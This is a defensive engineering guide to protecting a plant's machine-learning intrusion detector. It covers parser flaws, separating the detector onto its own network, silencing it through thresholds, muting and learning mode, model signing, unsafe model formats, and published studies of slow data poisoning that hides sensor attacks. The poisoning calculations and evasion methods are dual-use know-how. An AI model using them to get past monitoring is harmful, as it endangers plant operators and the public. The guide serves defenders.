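A parser is the part of a program that interprets incoming data. A network detector has many parsers, often one for each protocol, and all of them read traffic that an intruder may have written. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-22259* (2026) describes a flaw in the widely used detector Suricata. Crafted traffic in DNP3, a protocol common among utilities, could make Suricata use so much memory that the operating system shut it down. NVD's *CVE-2022-20685*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a similar flaw in the detector Snort, which could hang while reading Modbus, another industrial protocol. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0218* (2024) describes malformed packets that stop the commercial detector Guardian from updating its information about the network, possibly until someone restarts the module.

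Other flaws let an attacker target the analyst using the detector. Nozomi Networks disclosed one in its Guardian product in *HTML injection in Asset List in Guardian/CMC before 25.5.0* (2025). An attacker could send packets containing HTML, which Guardian stored with its list of devices. When an analyst opened the list, the HTML could display a convincing request for a password. Existing protections prevented it from running full scripts.

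The vendors have fixed these flaws, but similar ones will appear, and attacks that exploit them may not need a reply from the target. A diode would let the packets for such an attack through with the rest of the traffic. NCSC recommends diodes for bringing network captures into an isolated monitoring network, but warns that the parsers behind them remain exposed. For stronger protection, it expects hardware to check the structure of the data before any software reads it.

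That is probably beyond a small plant's budget, but cheaper measures help. The plant can turn off parsers for protocols it doesn't use, as Suricata does with DNP3 by default. It can run the remaining parsers on the receiving computer, which holds no models or settings, and have the detector raise an alarm if that computer stops responding. The detector zone also needs regular security updates, which someone must check and carry in, even though isolation makes it tempting to leave the software unpatched for years.

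### Passive listening or active queries

A passive detector only monitors network traffic. An active one also queries devices, for example to check which software version a PLC runs. Queries can reveal changes that traffic doesn't. An intruder might change the PLC's program in one short session, perhaps before the detector was installed, and the PLC's messages could look normal afterwards. A query can fetch the program for comparison with an approved copy. Encryption is another reason to use queries, since a detector on the network may be unable to tell whether encrypted traffic is malicious. NIST suggests collecting data before or after encryption, for example on the computers themselves.

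But active scanning can crash PLCs, as OT Security Notes warns, and it requires a path from the detector to the devices. It may also require the detector to hold their passwords. Nozomi Networks' *Disabled and non-configurable certificate/host key validation in Smart Polling* (2026) describes a flaw in the company's own querying function, which didn't check the identity of the devices it contacted. Someone between the function and a device could pose as the device, capture the login and use it on the real one. Nozomi Networks' *Incorrect authorization in Smart Polling configuration in Guardian/CMC before 26.3.0* (2026) describes another flaw, through which a user with limited rights could change the function's settings and disrupt monitoring of the plant's equipment.

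Passive listening is the better default. A plant that needs to query the PLC can put a small computer with read-only access to it in the monitored zone and send the results out through the diode. An intruder could falsify those results but would gain no access to the detector.

*A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) puts the detector inside the PLC instead. It argues that mirrored ports reveal little about attacks that begin at an operator's screen or on the path from the sensors, and it reports high accuracy on a scale model of an oil terminal. Such a detector monitors traffic that a tap elsewhere would miss. But someone who can reprogram the PLC may be able to disable it, so it makes more sense as an addition to a separate detector than as a replacement.

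### On site or in the cloud

Cloud hosting has advantages for a small plant, because a detector on a vendor's servers shares no host, backup system or local administrator with the control network, and the vendor may employ security staff that the plant could not afford. The plant can still send its readings one way, since the diode in ESTCP's trial can send data to a cloud service.

The disadvantages of a cloud detector come from depending on an outside provider. CISA lists delays, new attack paths from the internet, and the chance that a model trained on process data will retain some of it. It advises asking vendors whether their products can run on site. NIST adds that connection problems can make cloud services less available to control systems. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters when the tank takes two hours to overflow, but a lost connection is more serious. Plants may disconnect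 from outside networks during an attack, and a cloud detector could then lose its readings just when the operators need it. NCSC suggests that hardware-enforced one-way links may be able to stay up, though the alarms would still have to come back some other way, perhaps by telephone.

On-site hosting is safer for a plant that can maintain a properly separate server. A cloud detector may well be better for a plant where one overworked administrator runs every system with the same password.

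### Alerts or automatic action

Some detectors can also block traffic or send commands to equipment. This allows a faster response when a process could become dangerous before an operator can read an alarm, but it also means that false alarms trigger action. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of normal scores and the detector produces one score a minute, about 14 scores would exceed it on an ordinary day. If each of those stopped the pump, the detector would itself be a hazard. An intruder could also use false readings to trigger an unwanted shutdown. A detector that commands the PLC also needs a path back into the monitored zone, which the diode was meant to remove.

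NCSC says that monitoring systems should have no direct control over plant equipment, and CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where a process needs a fast response, a simple safety device can provide it. In the example plant, a float switch at 2.5 metres, wired directly to the pump's starter, would begin emptying the tank about 70 minutes into the overflow attack, regardless of what the level sensor, PLC or detector reported.

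As a compromise, NIST suggests placing automatic blocking higher up in the network, for example at the edge of the buffer network. There the detector could close the integrator's remote session if the session looked suspicious. A false alarm would interrupt a maintenance job but would not affect the pump.

### One compromised workstation, two networks

Suppose an intruder takes over the engineering workstation on the original flat network. The intruder uses the saved login to open the detector's settings page and raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20. The largest residual in the overflow example was 0.17, so that attack would no longer trigger an alarm. If the administrator later logs in to the workstation to fix a problem, the intruder may capture that password too and gain control of the historian and the model file. The intruder then reprograms the PLC to report a constant 1.20 metres.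 The tank overflows two hours later, and the detector raises no alarm.

In the separated plant, the intruder can still reprogram the PLC, because the workstation is used for that. But the workstation has no login for the detector and can't open a connection to it. Training data now comes from copies in the detector zone, which stay intact even if the intruder changes the historian's old records. Crafted packets might crash the receiving computer, but the detector would raise an alarm when data stopped arriving. When the PLC starts to report 1.20 metres, the tap and the diode deliver that value to a detector whose threshold is still 0.10. The alarm sounds in the third minute, with nearly two hours left to act.

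A more patient intruder could keep the false level inside the blind band. The tap copies the value, the diode carries it across, and the receiving computer accepts it because it is correctly formatted. The value then joins the records that the plant may use to retrain the model. The one-way link protects the model from intrusion, but it does not filter out false readings.

### Tests that show the separation is real

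Network diagrams go out of date when someone adds a cable during a repair, or connects the detector to the office network to install an update, and nobody removes the connection afterwards. The plant should therefore test the separation when it builds the detector zone and again after any change to the network.

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| From the workstation, try to connect to every address in the detector zone | No answer | A forgotten cable or firewall rule |
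| From the detector zone, send packets towards the PLC | A capture on the monitored side shows none of them | A wrongly fitted diode, or a tap that can transmit |
| At the detector's own keyboard, try every account from the monitored zone | Every login fails | A shared password or directory |
| Switch off the monitored zone's directory, backup and time servers for an hour | The detector keeps running and staff can log in | A hidden dependency |
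| Send 1,000 numbered test records | All 1,000 arrive | A slow receiver or a busy mirrored port |
| Unplug the feed | An alarm within five minutes | No check for silence |

In the diode trial, ESTCP had specialist testers try to send information backwards through the device and to disable it. Dunn and Patel (2021), in *Physical Cybersecurity*, name Army and Navy teams as the testers and report that the diode performed as expected. Dunn works for the manufacturer, but the testers did not. They tested only the device, not a whole plant, so their result can't rule out a shared password or a second cable elsewhere in a plant.

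A mirrored port needs a further check because it can deliver most traffic but miss some kinds entirely. A guide from Dragos recommends generating known traffic with the plant's own engineering tools and confirming that it appears in the capture. Tests that send anything to a PLC or switch off a server should run during a maintenance window, and tests with malformed packets should run on spare equipment.

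Another test sends a false reading across the link. During maintenance, the engineer replaces the level sensor with a signal generator set to 1.20 metres while the actual tank level is 1.80 metres. If the link works properly, the detector zone receives a reading of exactly 1.20 metres.

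## Protecting the detector's settings and stored models

Separate networks keep an intruder on the engineering workstation away from the detector, but they don't stop someone who logs in to the detector zone with a valid account. That person may be an intruder with stolen credentials or an engineer who wants fewer alarms. Neither needs to poison data, because a small change to the settings or files can silence the detector within seconds.

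### Silencing a detector without poisoning it

The intruder on the flat network hid the overflow attack by raising the threshold. Removing the level sensor from the list of signals that the detector scores hides it more thoroughly. In that attack, the errors on the other signals were only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04. Without the level signal, these become the residuals, so the detector would miss the attack even at a threshold of 0.05. The engineer can cause the same problem by accident by dropping a faulty sensor for a week and forgetting to put it back.

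Muting an alert leaves the model and the threshold unchanged. Nozomi Networks' *Guardian Administrator Guide* (2026) describes rules that mute alerts by source, destination, protocol or type, and a "security profile" that hides categories of alerts. By default, Guardian doesn't store an alert that the profile hides unless it belongs to an incident, so lowering the profile also loses evidence that investigators may need later. Plants should turn on the save_invisible_alerts setting, which makes Guardian keep these alerts.

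Learning mode is riskier because its effects remain after someone switches it off. Microsoft's *Create a learned baseline of OT alerts* describes this mode in Defender for IoT, a detector for industrial networks. The first learning period normally lasts two to six weeks. During that time the sensor still raises alerts about malware and protocol violations, but not about departures from the baseline, so it can learn to treat an intruder's connections as normal.

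Some learning also starts without anyone requesting it. In Defender for IoT, a device that appears later, which could be an intruder's laptop, gets seven days of learning. The sensor may also extend learning for some alerts when traffic changes significantly, as it might during an intrusion. After learning ends, anyone with an analyst or administrator account can mark an alert as "learned", and similar activity then raises no new alerts.

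Anyone with write access to one folder can replace the model file. They could install a network that reconstructs almost any reading accurately, or copy back an old model.

### Keeping the settings away from the people who run the plant

Configuration separation means that the detector's settings exist only in the detector zone, and that the people who can change them don't administer the control system. In the example plant, the process engineer both changes the settings and administers the control system. The plant could give control of the settings to its quality manager, who has no account on the PLC or the historian. The engineer knows best which settings make sense, so the engineer would propose each change and the quality manager would approve and apply it. A plant with no suitable second person could share an approver with a neighbouring utility, but changes would take longer.

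The settings should be in text files under version control, which keeps every earlier version with its author and date. Each proposed change should include the old value, the new value, the reason, and the result of replaying a month of stored readings and a recording of the overflow attack with the new setting. A reviewer may see nothing wrong with a change from 0.10 to 0.20, but the replay would show that the overflow alarm disappears.

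The version-control software should refuse a change if the same person proposes and approves it. The server's administrator could still edit the files directly, so the quality manager can sign the approved files with a key that the administrator doesn't have, and the detector can reject unsigned ones. But an administrator could also replace the detector program with a version that skips the signature check. A daily comparison of the program and its settings, run from the quality manager's own computer, makes this harder to hide, though a plant with so few staff probably can't rule it out.

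Many commercial detectors keep their settings behind a web page instead of in files. The plant can export these settings daily and compare them with the approved version. For companies with several sites, Nozomi Networks offers a policy called "upstream_only", which makes each sensor follow only the alert rules set on a central console. An intruder with an account on one sensor then can't add a rule there to mute alerts, but the console becomes a more valuable target.

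Every suppression rule needs an expiry date. Guardian has a "Mute" action and a "Mute until" action, which takes a date, and the plant should allow only the second. Rules should also be narrow. If the engineer recalibrates the level sensor from 09:00 to 11:00, the rule should cover only alarms about that signal and end at 11:30. The detector should keep recording the alarms it mutes, so that the quality manager can check whether any began before the work or continued after it.

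Learning mode should stay locked unless an approved request specifies when it starts and ends. Before learning starts, the engineer should resolve all open alarms and save a copy of the current baseline. The request should cover as little as possible. Guardian controls network learning and process learning separately, so after replacing a pump, engineers can let Guardian relearn how the process behaves and still receive alarms about unfamiliar connections.

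The default settings of products that learn automatically need closer review. Guardian's default, "Adaptive Learning", raises no alert for a new device that resembles those already installed. The "Strict" alternative reports every deviation but takes more effort to maintain. That effort is probably manageable in a plant with one PLC and few changes.

### From training to use

In the example plant, training produces a folder containing the network's weights, the threshold, the window length and the list of signals. The plant keeps these together because a threshold chosen for one model may not suit the next.

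The training computer first calculates a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that depends on every byte. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The computer then lists the hashes in a manifest, and the signer signs the whole manifest. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends this over signing each file separately. With separate signatures, someone could combine new weights with an old threshold, and both files would pass the signature check. The manifest should also contain a version number, because an old manifest still has a valid signature and still matches the old model. The detector should accept only the version specified in the approved settings.

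A person or program signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI advises signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter the model between training and release. It also sees value in a second signature at release. In the example plant, the training computer signs when training ends, the quality manager signs after the model passes its release tests, and the detector requires both signatures.

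Long training runs need protection before they finish. In the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac describes interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs. They tampered with a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state), and the job restarted from it. A signature on the finished model would not have revealed the tampering. A small autoencoder may train quickly enough to need no checkpoints, but larger models should have signed ones.

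Anyone who obtains a private key can sign a malicious model. The quality manager's key should therefore be kept on a hardware device that does the signing itself and never releases the key. Sigstore's *Releases*, the release notes for a free model-signing tool, list support for such devices from version 1.1.0. The device should be stored in a safe when not in use, because an intruder may be able to sign models with it if someone leaves it plugged in. The detector's copy of the public key also needs protection, because intruders who replace it with their own can get models they have signed past the signature check.

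The signed folder then goes into storage that the detector's account can read but not change. The training program writes to a different folder, and only the release step copies files from there into the protected storage. The plant also keeps a copy on a disk that stays disconnected, together with the detector program and the preprocessing code, since the weights are useless without them. Staff should practise restoring from this disk.

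The detector should check the signatures and hashes every time it loads a model, immediately before it reads the files into memory. An earlier check leaves time for someone to swap them. In July 2026 Maruseac described signature checking within machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch only as a future possibility. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that checks models for programs running under Kubernetes, a system for managing software on groups of servers. If the check fails, the program doesn't start. The tool's developers still considered it an early version. A small plant is unlikely to use Kubernetes, but a short start-up script can do the same job.

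The plant also has to test the check. Version 1.0.1 of Sigstore's tool fixed a bug in which the command reported success when verification had failed. A start-up script that relied on the earlier version would have accepted any altered model. After each update to the tool, the engineer should try to load a deliberately damaged copy of the model and confirm that the detector rejects it. The plant should also leave off the tool's option to ignore files that are missing from the manifest, because an intruder could then add a file without being detected.

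A detector that checks its model only when loading it will go 90 days without a check if it runs that long without a restart. A daily hash check of the stored files would reveal a replacement before the next restart, but not a change to the copy in memory.

When a check fails during a planned update, the detector can keep running the model it already has. After a restart it has no model in memory, so it should load the last approved one from protected storage and check that too. If no model passes, simple rules can take over, such as fixed level limits and a comparison of the level with the flows. CISA also recommends keeping a known good state to restore from and setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Every fallback must raise an alarm on the separate screen, because an intruder might damage the current model to bring back a weaker one.

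### Model files that can run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, a Python format still widely used for exchanging models, stores the steps for rebuilding an object, and the loading program carries them out. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that these steps can include nearly any operation. A malicious file can therefore take over the detector's server as it loads, so the signature check has to come before any loading, even for inspection.

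*DITTO* (2026) contrasts such code-based formats with data-based ones, which restrict a file to a fixed structure. Choosing a data-based format helps, but less than its reputation suggests. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined two loaders that their developers presented as safe: the "safe mode" of Keras, a neural-network library, and Skops, a format for the scikit-learn library. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which allowed a crafted model to run code on loading. One flaw made Keras ignore safe mode without warning when it loaded a file in an older format. The Keras developers have since fixed that flaw, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary.

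| Format | What the file holds | Can loading it run code? | Use in the example plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle or joblib, unrestricted | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Yes, by design | Banned |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of calculations and the weights | Yes, by design | Avoided |
| Keras with safe mode | A description of the network and the weights | Yes, in versions with known flaws | Only with valid signatures and current software |
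| PyTorch, weights only | Pickle data read by a restricted loader | The loader blocks most routes | Acceptable for weights |
| ONNX | A graph built from a limited set of operations | Unlikely | Suitable for finished models |
| Safetensors | Weights only | Not by design; independent audits support this | Preferred |

Safetensors files don't include the network's structure, so the plant has to supply that as code. Digregorio and colleagues point out that with weights-only formats, this code is what has to be trusted. The example plant reviews the code and puts it in the same signed folder as the weights. Detectors built with scikit-learn can often use ONNX, which scikit-learn's documentation calls the most secure option, but many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it.

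Digregorio and colleagues cite a three-month study that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A plant that trains its own detector is much less exposed to malicious files, provided it doesn't start from a downloaded model. If a vendor's product accepts only pickle files, the plant should load them under an account that has no network access and can't change other files.

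### Signing tools and bills of materials in 2026

Sigstore's tool follows the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which works with any model format. The first stable release came out in April 2025. As of July 2026, OpenSSF said version 1.2 was due soon and the developers planned to add signatures for datasets. Version 2 is meant to combine several signed statements about a model, such as its test score and the model it came from, in one file. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that Nvidia has signed every model published in its catalogue since March 2025.

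The tool supports several signing methods, and Maruseac recommends Sigstore's "keyless" one. Signers log in with an existing account and receive a short-lived certificate, so they have no long-term key to lose. This normally requires an online service. An isolated plant can run a private copy, but a hardware device and a plain public key are simpler for one detector.

A bill of materials lists a product's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems, to supplement the ordinary software bill of materials. It includes the model's hash, how the developer trained the model, each dataset's hash and origin, the software the model depends on, and a signature by the list's author. If researchers announce another flaw in Keras, a plant with this list can quickly check whether its detector uses Keras.

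The G7 list is voluntary, and the working group warns that it isn't sufficient without other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. It also has no specific entry for detection thresholds or suppression rules, so the plant has to keep its own record of those. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, a notice for water utilities, suggests also using the list to find out which external services an AI product relies on. If a detector is behind a data diode, functions that depend on those services may not work.

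### Updates from the vendor

A vendor update can replace much of the detector at once, so the plant should turn off automatic updates and check the vendor's signature on a separate computer before carrying the files into the detector zone.

The check must confirm who signed, because a valid signature from an unknown signer is no reason to trust the file. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its models to check for a specific IBM identity. A model's name alone doesn't reliably identify its source. Maruseac mentions that several publishers offer versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, including security researchers who uploaded malicious ones to demonstrate this.

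A valid signature doesn't guarantee a clean update. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds incident, in which attackers got malicious software to customers under a valid signature. The engineer should first install the update on a spare machine, export the settings before and after, and compare them. If the update changes the model, the new model should go through the same tests as one trained in-house. The previous version should stay in offline storage.

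This takes time, and meanwhile known flaws in the old version stay unpatched. The plant can reduce the delay by asking the vendor to supply security fixes separately from new models and default settings. CISA suggests other contract terms, including a bill of materials, disclosure of where the vendor hosts the models, operator control over turning AI features on and off, and a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice. The plant should also ask whether an update can restart learning or reset the threshold, since either could undo months of careful control.

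### Expired keys, emergencies and sites without internet

Certificates, which link a signing key to a named person or organisation, usually expire. If the quality manager's certificate expires on a Saturday and the detector's server restarts on Sunday, a strict check would reject a good model. The plant can set a reminder to sign the model again two months before the expiry date, or use a plain key pair with no expiry date and replace it on a fixed schedule. It should also register a spare signing device in case someone loses the first.

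*One Signature Certificates* (Santesson and Housley, 2026) proposes avoiding the expiry problem with a certificate that never expires. The signer creates a key, uses it for a single signature and then destroys it. The proposal is still a draft, so it's too early for plants to plan around it.

Two-person approval is hard to arrange at night, when a faulty sensor may be producing an alarm every minute. If the rules don't let operators silence the alarm, they will probably find another way, such as turning off the screen. The example plant could let one operator mute one alarm for 60 minutes, with an automatic message to the quality manager. Renewing the mute would require a second person. The pump is normally off only when the tank level is below 2 metres, and from there the tank takes at least 100 minutes to overflow. If an attack began when the mute did and was still producing large residuals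 when the mute ended, the alarm would return at least 40 minutes before an overflow. This exception to two-person approval should not cover learning mode or the model file.

Sites without internet access can check a signature with only the public key. If the plant uses Sigstore's online method elsewhere, staff can carry in the model with the offline bundle that Woodruff (2023) describes, which replaces the query to Sigstore's public log of signatures. Searching for new vulnerabilities requires outside information, so someone should compare a copy of the bill of materials with public databases on an office computer, perhaps once a week.

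### One changed byte and one badly trained model

Suppose an intruder gains write access to the model folder in the example plant and changes one byte in the threshold file, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90. The new threshold is far above any residual in the overflow example. When the detector next starts, it calculates the file's hash and finds that it doesn't match the manifest. The intruder could put the new hash in the manifest, but the signatures would then fail because the intruder has neither private key.

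Now suppose the level sensor has reported slightly false values for months, always inside the blind band, and the plant has retrained the detector on them several times without anyone touching the files. The newest model reconstructs the false reading of 1.20 metres as 1.26, 1.29 and 1.25 metres. The rescaled level errors are now 0.02, 0.03 and about 0.02, so the residuals for the overflow attack fall to 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04. These numbers are invented, like those in the original example. The training computer signs the model, and the quality manager signs it too because the release tests don't detect the problem.

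| Check | One changed byte | Model trained on false readings |
|---|---|---|
| Do the hashes match the manifest? | No | Yes |
| Are both signatures on the manifest valid? | Yes, if the intruder left it alone | Yes |
| What does the detector do? | Refuses the folder, raises an alarm and loads the protected copy | Loads the model |
| What happens in the overflow attack? | The alarm sounds in the third minute | No alarm sounds |

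The second model passes because it is the one the plant trained and approved. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. Inspecting the file wouldn't help either, because, according to Maruseac, nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious. The plant has to catch the problem by checking the data before training or testing the model before release.

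The manifest can still help with the clean-up if it includes the hash of the training data. Once someone discovers the false readings, the plant can use the hash to identify every model it trained on the same records.

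## How false sensor readings can still mislead an isolated detector

The badly trained model in the last example had valid signatures because nobody had broken into the detector zone. Its training data were already false when the level sensor sent them, and no access control can prevent that.

A falsified sensor reading misleads both the PLC and the detector. If the example plant's level sensor reads 20 centimetres too low, the PLC starts the pump at a true level of 2.20 metres instead of 2 metres, but the detector still receives an ordinary cycle between 1 and 2 metres. The flow meters don't reveal the error because the true and reported levels rise and fall at the same rate. The network tap's records match the historian's because both received the same false value. No model that uses only these signals can detect such a constant error, so someone has to check the tank with a dipstick or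 a separate gauge.

The overflow attack is easier to catch, because a level stuck at 1.20 metres breaks the pattern that the detector has learned.

### What the attacker has to achieve

To hide such an attack by poisoning, the attacker has to keep each false reading below the threshold without causing false alarms on genuine readings, while the process itself reacts. The attacker also has limited time. In tests with artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that poisoning could hide nearly any attack if they set no time limit. They consider this impractical in a real plant, because ordinary drift makes the poisoning less effective and operators are more likely to notice a long campaign. The defender's main concern is therefore how much false data an attack needs and how long the attacker must supply it.

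### The cost of moving an average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far false readings can mislead a very simple detector. It stores the mean of n past readings and accepts any new reading within a distance r (the radius) of that mean. Plant detectors are more complicated, but this one is simple enough for exact bounds. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can add readings but can't change stored ones, which fits a corrupted sensor that feeds a well-protected archive.

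Let D be the distance that the attacker moves the mean, measured in radii. Write c for the current mean and x for a new reading. If x replaces a randomly chosen old reading, x_old, the new mean is

c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n

On average, x_old equals c. The detector accepts x only if it lies within r of c, so each reading moves the mean by at most r/n on average, or 1/n of a radius. The number of false readings needed to move the mean by D radii is therefore about

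k = nD

If the detector keeps all its old readings, each new one counts for less. The first false reading is one of n + 1 readings, the next is one of n + 2, and so on. After k false readings, the mean has moved by at most about

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+k) ≈ ln(1 + k/n)

Solving for k gives

k ≈ n(e^D − 1)

The table shows the results of both formulas for a detector that starts with 10,000 readings. The times are based on one reading a minute, as in the example plant, and an attacker who falsifies every reading.

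| Distance moved | Each new reading replaces a random old one | All old readings kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 5,000 readings (3.5 days) | 6,500 readings (4.5 days) |
| 1 radius | 10,000 readings (7 days) | 17,200 readings (12 days) |
| 2 radii | 20,000 readings (14 days) | 63,900 readings (44 days) |
| 3 radii | 30,000 readings (21 days) | 191,000 readings (133 days) |

Keeping old data makes a move of 3 radii take more than six times as long, but it adds only a day to a move of half a radius. It is therefore a poor defence against an attack just outside the normal range.

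Keeping every reading also slows legitimate learning. Suppose a repair permanently shifts the genuine readings. With random replacement, the detector's mean moves 90% of the way to the new level after about 23,000 readings, or 16 days. If the detector keeps everything, this takes 90,000 readings, or about two months, and the delay grows with the archive. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large but limited store as a compromise. Doubling the store's size doubles both the number of false readings the attacker needs and the time the detector takes to adapt.

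The choice of which reading to discard makes only a limited difference. Discarding the oldest protects the detector about as poorly as discarding one at random. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored reading most similar to the new one, which keeps the collection varied. The effort required of the attacker still grew only in proportion to the distance, and the attack became easier as the number of measured features increased.

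Other kinds of detector need their own estimates of how many poison samples an attack requires. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the minimum for three common methods (DBSCAN, LOF and the one-class SVM) and checks the estimates on standard test datasets. Plant operators could use these estimates when choosing a detector, provided they also consider how many false readings one sensor could deliver between checks.

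### When genuine readings limit the attacker

The calculation changes if some of the new readings are genuine. Let ν be the share that the attacker supplies. Each false reading pushes the mean away by up to one radius divided by n. Each genuine reading pulls it back, and the pull grows with the distance already moved. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the mean can't move further than

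D = ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 10% of the readings can move the mean by only 0.11 radii. Moving it by 3 radii would require 75% of them.

Kloft and Laskov tested poisoning with 2,950 ordinary requests to a web server and 69 attacks of 20 kinds. When the attacker controlled all new data, replacing at most 35% of the original training data was enough for the attacks to succeed. With genuine requests mixed in, they calculated that the attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the new data, depending on the kind of attack. In simulation, the attack with a calculated share of 15.2% failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. These shares are low because the attacks lay outside the detector's boundary by less than a fifth of its radius.

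A busy website receives requests from thousands of people, which dilute an attacker's contribution. The example plant has only one level sensor, so if an attacker falsifies its readings continuously, all the level data are false and the limit no longer applies. This result gives the plant some protection only if the attacker falsifies the readings part of the time, or if the training data include genuine readings from other periods.

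As the mean moves, more genuine readings fall outside the radius and raise false alarms, which also helps reveal the attack. Kloft and Laskov propose that the detector stop learning and return to a safe earlier state when the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit. In their data, the detector normally raised false alarms on 0.1% of requests, and 0.5% was a workable limit. They suggest holding new training data for perhaps 24 hours so that operators can estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it.

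If an attacker controls the only sensor, the false alarms may not start until the falsification stops. Once the detector's mean has moved 3 radii, every reading from inside the original boundary lies at least 2 radii from the new mean, so the detector rejects them all. If alarms begin just after a technician replaces or recalibrates a sensor, the plant should check the old sensor and the training data before retraining the detector to silence the alarms.

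### Changing the method instead of limiting the data

A year before Kloft and Laskov's analysis, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined a detector for backbone networks, the large networks that carry traffic between smaller ones. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of measurements that account for most of the normal variation, and treated traffic that didn't fit them as suspicious.

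*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account of this research, describes an attacker who adds traffic while the detector is learning. The added traffic distorts the combinations, so the detector can't effectively detect a later denial-of-service attack. The researchers replaced the standard calculation with a more robust one. The new detector resisted the poisoning and raised far fewer false alarms afterwards.

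Robust methods, such as using the median, generally give less weight to unusual points. If nine readings are 1.50 metres and one is 3 metres, the mean is 1.65 metres but the median is still 1.50. Kloft and Laskov instead kept the ordinary mean and limited the attacker's share of the data and the false-alarm rate. A plant can combine the two approaches, but both work best when most of the data are genuine. If a sensor reports slightly false values for months, those values become the majority, and a robust method may well treat them as normal.

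Neither study pairs its network traffic with a physical process that reacts to the attack. In a plant, a false reading that poisons the detector also alters the next genuine readings from other sensors, for example by starting a pump.

### Plant detectors from 2020 to 2022

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) were the first to test slow poisoning on autoencoders that monitor a physical process. They assumed that a sensor was corrupted and that the detector retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm.

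The study used ten sensor attacks from the SWaT recordings and left out five others because their sensors behaved too differently in the normal and attack periods. Each model covered the attacked sensor and one related signal, such as a tank's level and its inflow. The detection threshold was 0.2 on signals scaled to a span of 1. Neither of the study's two poisoning methods could hide any of the ten attacks at full size.

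Kravchik and Shabtai then made the attacks smaller and hid four. One of these needed no poisoning because its residual was already below the threshold. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped the fourth. They concluded that detectors based on a plant's physics are hard to manipulate.

That result did not hold in 2021, when Kravchik and colleagues tested seven of the same attacks, all on tank levels, with three or four signals in each model. The simpler poisoning method hid all seven when the network read two time steps at once, and six when it read 10, 20 or 30. The other method hid four to six. Successful attacks needed 1 to 39 poison samples. Each sample is a series of readings covering at least one full cycle of the process, so even one can contain hundreds of false values.

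The two studies differ in how they reconstructed the attacks. The SWaT recordings contain the false readings from each attack but not the true readings during it. The 2020 tests used the recorded attacks. For the 2021 tests, the researchers decided that guessing the true readings would distort the results, so they applied the same kinds of falsification to normal data, where they knew the true values. They also dropped three attacks on pressure and flow sensors. In two of those, the false reading had a scaled magnitude above 20, while normal readings range from 0 to 1.

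Two attacks on SWaT's first tank allow a fairly close comparison of the 2020 and 2021 studies. Both studies used the same four signals, the same threshold of 0.2 and an input of two time steps. In 2020 the four-signal model resisted even reduced versions of these attacks, but in 2021 one or two poison samples hid them. The new attack data seem the most likely explanation, but the studies don't isolate which change mattered most. A plant therefore shouldn't rely on extra signals alone, although they still give the attacker more readings to keep consistent.

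Both studies used fixed recordings, in which the process can't respond to a false reading. In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues repeated the work on two more water datasets, where poisoning succeeded in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, method and input length. They then moved to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that many engineers use to test control systems. It has 41 measurements and 20 controllers, and it shuts down if pressure, temperature or a liquid level passes a safety limit.

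Four attacks falsified readings from one flow sensor for two to three hours to force a shutdown. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts for each attack. Poisoning used 11, 5, 4 and 4 samples for the four attacks respectively, after which the detector raised no alerts for three of them. For the other it raised 71, but only after the false readings had ended and just before the shutdown, too late to help an operator.

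| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022, chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | Ten recorded SWaT attacks | Seven SWaT tank-level attacks, recreated on normal data | Four new attacks |
| Does the process react? | No | No | Yes, in simulation |
| Full-size attacks hidden | None | Four to seven, depending on method and input length | All four, one with late alerts |
| Poison samples when successful | None succeeded | 1 to 39 | 4 to 11 |

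The attack was harder than it looks from the small numbers in the last column. The 20 controllers kept correcting for the false readings, and these corrections changed other signals and could expose the poisoning. The researchers had to build separate models to predict those changes and to predict when the plant would shut down. The shutdown models used 518 to 19,537 simulated cases, depending on the attack. One of the two poisoning methods was too unpredictable to use.

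An outsider can't run thousands of experiments on a working plant without someone noticing. A well-funded group might build a good simulation, but any error in it could cause the real attack to trigger an alarm or an early shutdown. In one set of tests, the plant shut down more often after poisoning, and in response to smaller falsifications. Unexplained safety shutdowns are therefore a reason to inspect the sensors as well as the control equipment.

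The time needed to calculate the poison is a smaller obstacle. Kravchik and colleagues consider their methods too slow for real-time poisoning, but each step took only 28 to 84 seconds on a small rented server. That delay does not protect a plant that retrains its detector once a month.

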